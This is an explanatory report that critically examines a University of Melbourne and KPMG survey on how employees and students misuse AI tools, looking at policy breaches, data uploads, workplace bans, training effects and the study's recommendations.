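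Totals like these should be treated with caution. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit that found serious flaws in papers pooling the results of many studies of AI in education. All of the papers had reached favorable conclusions. Many experiments also test AI under conditions designed to help students learn, whereas most students in the Melbourne survey use free public tools, often with little guidance. Deming himself says that "the status quo is the worst way to use AI". He describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm and 49% on a supervised final. The final may have been harder, but a gap that large suggests that many students had learned less than their midterm scores implied.

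The experiments support the worry that students lose skills when they have AI do the work, but not the broader worry that using AI at all has this effect. Among students who use AI, 57% say that they at least sometimes rely on it to do something rather than learning how. Nobody yet knows how long the losses or gains last, since Walker and colleagues found no evidence on long-term learning. It is also unclear how far the results apply to employees, who will usually keep access to the tool and so may never need to pass a test without it. But they still need to know enough about their work to recognize when the tool is wrong.

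## Broken rules, workplace policies and training

Gillespie and colleagues asked about broken rules separately from careless reliance on AI. Employees can break a rule by using a chatbot even if they check all its output, and they can use one carelessly with their employer's full approval. The survey also asked which policies, safeguards and training employers and education providers offered, because the researchers suspect that gaps in these encourage misuse. Their figures on bans and training fit that suspicion poorly.

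### Broken rules, unclear rules and inappropriate use

As before, the percentages are shares of those who use AI, and "ever" includes "rarely". Only employees answered the question about company information.

| | Employees, ever | Employees, at least sometimes | Students, ever | Students, at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% | 31% | 59% | 39% |
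| Used AI without knowing whether it is allowed | 56% | 38% | 73% | 54% |
| Used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate | 47% | 31% | 56% | 33% |
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 48% | 34% | n/a | n/a |
| Uploaded copyrighted material or intellectual property to a generative AI tool | 49% | 34% | 53% | 36% |

Of the employees who use AI, 44% reported breaking a policy, most of them more than rarely. Counting those who did so only rarely therefore inflates this figure less than the figure for mistakes. The share among all employees, including those who never use AI, is about 32%. The survey did not cover whether people who broke a rule knew of it at the time, so some may have learned of it only afterwards.

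Using AI without knowing whether it is allowed, as 56% of employees reported doing, may be acceptable. A new recruit who asks Copilot to summarize a public report before anyone at the firm has mentioned AI to her would count towards this figure, whether her employer allows such use, forbids it or has never thought about it. The figure is higher for students, perhaps because their rules can change from one course to the next.

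The phrase "could be considered inappropriate" is even vaguer. A manager who has a chatbot write a condolence letter to a colleague probably breaks no policy, but many people would find it distasteful. The wording also leaves open whose judgment counts. A scrupulous employee could answer "sometimes" because of conduct that nobody else would mind, and a less scrupulous one could answer "never" after doing something much worse.

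### Company information in public tools

Gillespie and colleagues and the University of Melbourne's press release both present uploading company information as an example of breaking policy, but the survey question on uploads did not mention a policy. Among employees who use AI, 48% said they had uploaded company information and 44% said they had broken a policy, so at least 4% had uploaded company information but said they had never broken a policy.

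The CHRO Association, a US group for heads of human resources, wrote in its summary of the American results that 44% had broken company policies, "46% of whom" had uploaded sensitive data. That would mean about 20% of AI users had uploaded such data. But the global study treats uploads and breaches as separate questions, so the 46% is almost certainly a share of all US employees who use AI.

Uploading company information is risky whether or not the employer has a rule against it. When a recruiter pastes a list of job applicants into a free chatbot, the list goes to another company's servers, and her employer cannot get it back. Depending on the tool and its settings, the provider may store the text or use it to train later models, and hackers may steal it. The employer also has duties to the applicants under privacy law. Digital Watch's *AI in the workplace raises critical governance and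 shadow use challenges* lists data leakage and legal exposure among the possible results.

It is unknown how many of these uploads were dangerous. Gillespie and colleagues describe the information as "sensitive", such as financial, sales or customer information, but the question in their chart is worded only as "company information", which would include both published sales figures and a secret takeover bid. The survey also had no question about whether any harm followed. Among employees whose organizations use AI, 35% said that AI had increased privacy and compliance risks and 19% said that it had reduced them, but most employees are in a poor position to judge this.

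The figure for copyrighted material covers a similar range. Copyright Agency's *Riskier Business Generative AI White Paper* (2025) quotes the head of operations at a mining company, who uploaded a journal article because they wanted to write about failure investigations. This may infringe copyright, but it reveals none of the company's secrets. The white paper also reports that 40% of respondents put other people's material into prompts every week. That figure includes people who only gave a link or a book title. The agency collects licence fees for Australian authors and publishers, so it has an interest in making such use look risky.

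### What employers and education providers offered

Gillespie and colleagues say two in five employees reported a policy or guidance on generative AI. Their chart divides these into 34% whose organization had a policy guiding its use and 6% whose organization banned it. Another 41% said there was no policy, and 19% did not know.

The 40% and 34% figures for workplace AI policies are both correct, but they measure different things, and people have confused them. A KPMG press release for the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man, published as Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, gives both as the share of people who have a workplace policy or guidance. It also says that "only 60% of organisations" provide training in responsible AI, but this can only be a share of employees, because the survey questioned employees, not organizations.

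The study's "half" for students, like its "two in five" for employees, includes bans. It combines the 31% who said their education provider had a policy guiding the use of generative AI with the 18% who said it had a ban. About a quarter did not know. A section heading says that half of students report a policy "guiding" generative AI use, which is accurate only if a ban counts as guidance. In a separate question, however, about half of students agreed that their provider had policies to ensure responsible use in learning and assessment.

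Only 47% of employees had any training or education in AI. That figure includes university courses and informal learning outside work, so fewer than 47% had received training from an employer. It also doesn't show what the training covered, because a computer science degree and a half-hour video about passwords and chatbots both count.

Employees in organizations that use AI gave a better report of their employers:

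| Share who agreed that their organization has | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards for responsible AI use | 55% | 71% |
| Policies and practices to govern responsible use | 50% | 65% |
| Training in responsible use | 52% | 70% |
| Measures to protect people's data | 62% | 75% |

These percentages are higher than those for generative AI policies partly because they exclude employees whose organizations do not use AI. The questions are also broader. A bank may have strict procedures for the AI that screens loan applications but no rule about ChatGPT.

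All of these figures are employees' perceptions, and nobody audited the employers. Some employees will have missed a policy that exists, while others will have assumed that safeguards were in place. Gillespie and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which most executives believed their AI systems met responsible AI principles, although fewer than a third had adopted the corresponding practices. Their statement that just under half of organizations in advanced economies may lack adequate support and governance therefore goes too far. It treats a share of employees as a share of organizations, but one large employer can account for many employees.

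Perceived support also fell between 2022 and 2024 in nine of the 17 countries surveyed in both years. In Finland, the share of employees who thought their organization supported and governed responsible AI use dropped from 52% to 41%. It seems more likely that employees began to expect more once they were using AI themselves than that employers did less.

Gallup surveys suggest that US employers have been slow to catch up since then. In 2025, 44% of US employees said their organization had begun integrating AI, 30% said it had general guidelines or formal policies, and 22% said it had a clear plan. By August 2026, the share reporting a clear plan had risen to only 26%, although the share of employees using AI at work had risen by 13 points over roughly the same period.

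Many employees use AI at work before their employer provides an official tool. According to a 2025 MIT report cited in People Managing People's *Is Your AI Strategy Already Obsolete?*, workers at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without approval, while only 40% of companies have official subscriptions. The 90% is a share of companies, and a few employees with ChatGPT accounts may be enough for a company to be included, so the figure does not show that most workers do this. It is consistent with the Melbourne finding that free public tools are more common at work than tools provided by employers.

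### Why breaches are more common under bans

The study's most surprising result on policies is that employees who use AI report more breaches where rules exist:

| Employer's policy on generative AI, according to the employee | Share reporting breaches |
|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
| Policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Employee does not know | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that bans "may be ineffective" and that having a policy does not guarantee compliance. The conclusion about compliance is clearly right, since 56% of AI users with a guiding policy reported breaches. The one about bans is much weaker, because the same reading of the table would imply that guidance is worse than having no policy at all. Gillespie and colleagues do not believe that, since they recommend more guidance.

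The definition of a breach partly explains the pattern. An employee whose company has no AI policy cannot break it, but she may still break a general rule about confidential data, which could account for the 33%. Under a ban, almost any use of generative AI at work is a breach. Some of these employees may use only voice assistants or other tools that the ban does not cover, which could explain why the figure under a ban is not closer to 100%.

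The percentages also leave out everyone who obeyed a ban by not using AI. In a hypothetical company with 100 employees, a ban on generative AI might lead 70 of them to stop using AI, while 20 of the other 30 ignore it. The breach rate among AI users would be 67%, but only 20 people would have broken a rule. In a similar company without a policy, 80 people might use AI and 26 of them might breach some other rule, a rate of 33%. The breach rate would be twice as high with the ban, even though the ban had reduced the number of breaches. The survey results cannot rule out such a case, because judging a ban requires knowing how many people it stopped from using AI.

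Another explanation is that some employers may have introduced a ban because staff had already leaked data. The questions set no time limit, so breaches from before the ban would still count. Employees who use AI heavily may also be more likely to know about the policy, either because they looked it up or because someone pointed it out after they broke it. Employees who do not know whether a policy exists are unlikely to report having broken it.

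Only 6% of employees work under a ban. That is about 1,900 people if every employee in the survey answered, and fewer once those who do not use AI are left out. In a group of this size, a gap as wide as 67% to 33% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the group averages at most about 40 people per country across 47 countries, and employers that ban generative AI may differ from others in their industry, the data they handle and how closely they monitor their staff.

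### Why trained employees report more misuse

Employees with AI training were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63%, compared with 46% of those without training), even though they engage critically with AI more often.

Trained employees may misuse AI more because they use it more and so have more chances to. Gillespie and colleagues still found a difference when they held frequency of use constant, but this control cannot remove the whole effect of heavier use. Two people who both use AI daily may differ greatly in how much they do with it, and one may have started two years earlier and so be more likely to have misused it at least once.

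Training accounts for only about 3% of the variation in misuse left over after frequency of use (partial eta squared of 0.03). By convention, 0.01 is a small effect and 0.06 a medium one, and the study reports only differences of at least 0.03. Knowing whether an employee has had training would therefore do little to help predict whether they misuse AI.

Age and income matter about as much as training. After controlling for how often people used AI, the researchers found more reported misuse among employees under 35 (65%) than among older employees, and more among high earners (70%) than among people on lower incomes. Industries did not differ under this control. High earners were also more likely to break AI policies. The young, high-earning and trained groups overlap heavily. In the full sample of the public, 70% of people with high incomes had AI training, compared with 18% of those with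 low incomes. The researchers mention controlling only for frequency of use, so some of the difference they found for training may be due to age or income.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that these groups formed bad habits before guidelines existed, trust AI too much, or feel that their knowledge or seniority entitles them to decide for themselves. Trained employees may also be better at recognizing misuse. Someone who has learned that customer names count as personal data will remember pasting them into a chatbot, while an untrained colleague may have done the same without thinking about it.

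These findings weaken the study's case for more training, though they don't show that training makes people behave worse. Melbourne Business School writes in its summary that a lack of training, guidance and governance "appears to be fuelling" complacent use. If that were the main cause, one would expect more misuse among employees without training or policies, but the survey found less. Training is also linked as weakly to critical engagement as it is to misuse, at 0.03 in both cases, so anyone who cites the first link in support of training cannot dismiss the second as too small to matter.

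Lockey and Gillespie (2025) wrote in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that AI literacy and training are associated with more critical engagement and "fewer errors". The study's published comparison combines mistakes with other kinds of misuse, and trained employees did worse on that measure. The claim about errors may still be true, but supporting it would require a separate figure for mistakes. Employers have other good reasons to train staff. For example, people cannot follow rules about personal data if they do not know what personal data is.

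Employees sometimes break AI rules they know. In July 2025 a partner at KPMG Australia, part of the firm that helped fund the study, took a mandatory course on AI. According to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*, the partner broke the firm's rules by uploading the course manual to an AI tool to answer an exam question, and KPMG's systems detected it in August. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that KPMG fined the partner A$10,000 and required a second attempt at the test. The firm also caught more than two dozen other staff using AI in internal tests. The manual was not a trade secret, so a breach of the rules may not involve sensitive material.

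### What the authors recommend

Gillespie and colleagues advise employers to give clear guidance on AI, train staff to use it critically, make specific people accountable for overseeing it and create an environment where employees can talk openly about how they use it. They want training to be part of onboarding, project work and performance reviews. In their later article, Lockey and Gillespie add that employers should spell out when AI is and is not appropriate, and track the results.

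The survey's findings best support clear guidance. More than half of employees who use AI have done so without knowing whether they were allowed to, and almost a fifth of employees do not know whether their organization has a policy. Telling them takes little effort. Guidance would not stop people who know the rules and ignore them, and giving them better tools may help more than improving the policy. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* says that unapproved use is often a sign of unmet need, time pressure or curiosity. Someone who pastes customer records into a free chatbot because the company offers nothing else would probably use a secure alternative. Yet the study's list of actions for leaders does not include providing approved tools, which Digital Watch's experts recommend along with monitoring where sensitive data goes.

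Oversight and openness can also conflict. The Australian guidance says employees want to be sure they will not suffer for disclosing their AI use. An employer that fines people for breaches will struggle to give that assurance, but staff have little reason to follow rules that are never enforced. Employers could compromise by forgiving breaches that employees report themselves and punishing serious ones they conceal. Gillespie and colleagues do not discuss this choice, and they did not ask survey respondents whether employers enforced their policies.

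The 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study says that "simply banning AI use is not a viable option" in education, but it includes no comparison of students with and without bans. It recommends teaching students to question and verify AI output, and moving assessment toward oral exams, problem-solving in class and work that students do with AI but check themselves. Oral exams and supervised classwork are also a kind of ban, but teachers can enforce them. They are therefore more promising than a rule against using AI at home, because teachers usually can't reliably tell who followed it.
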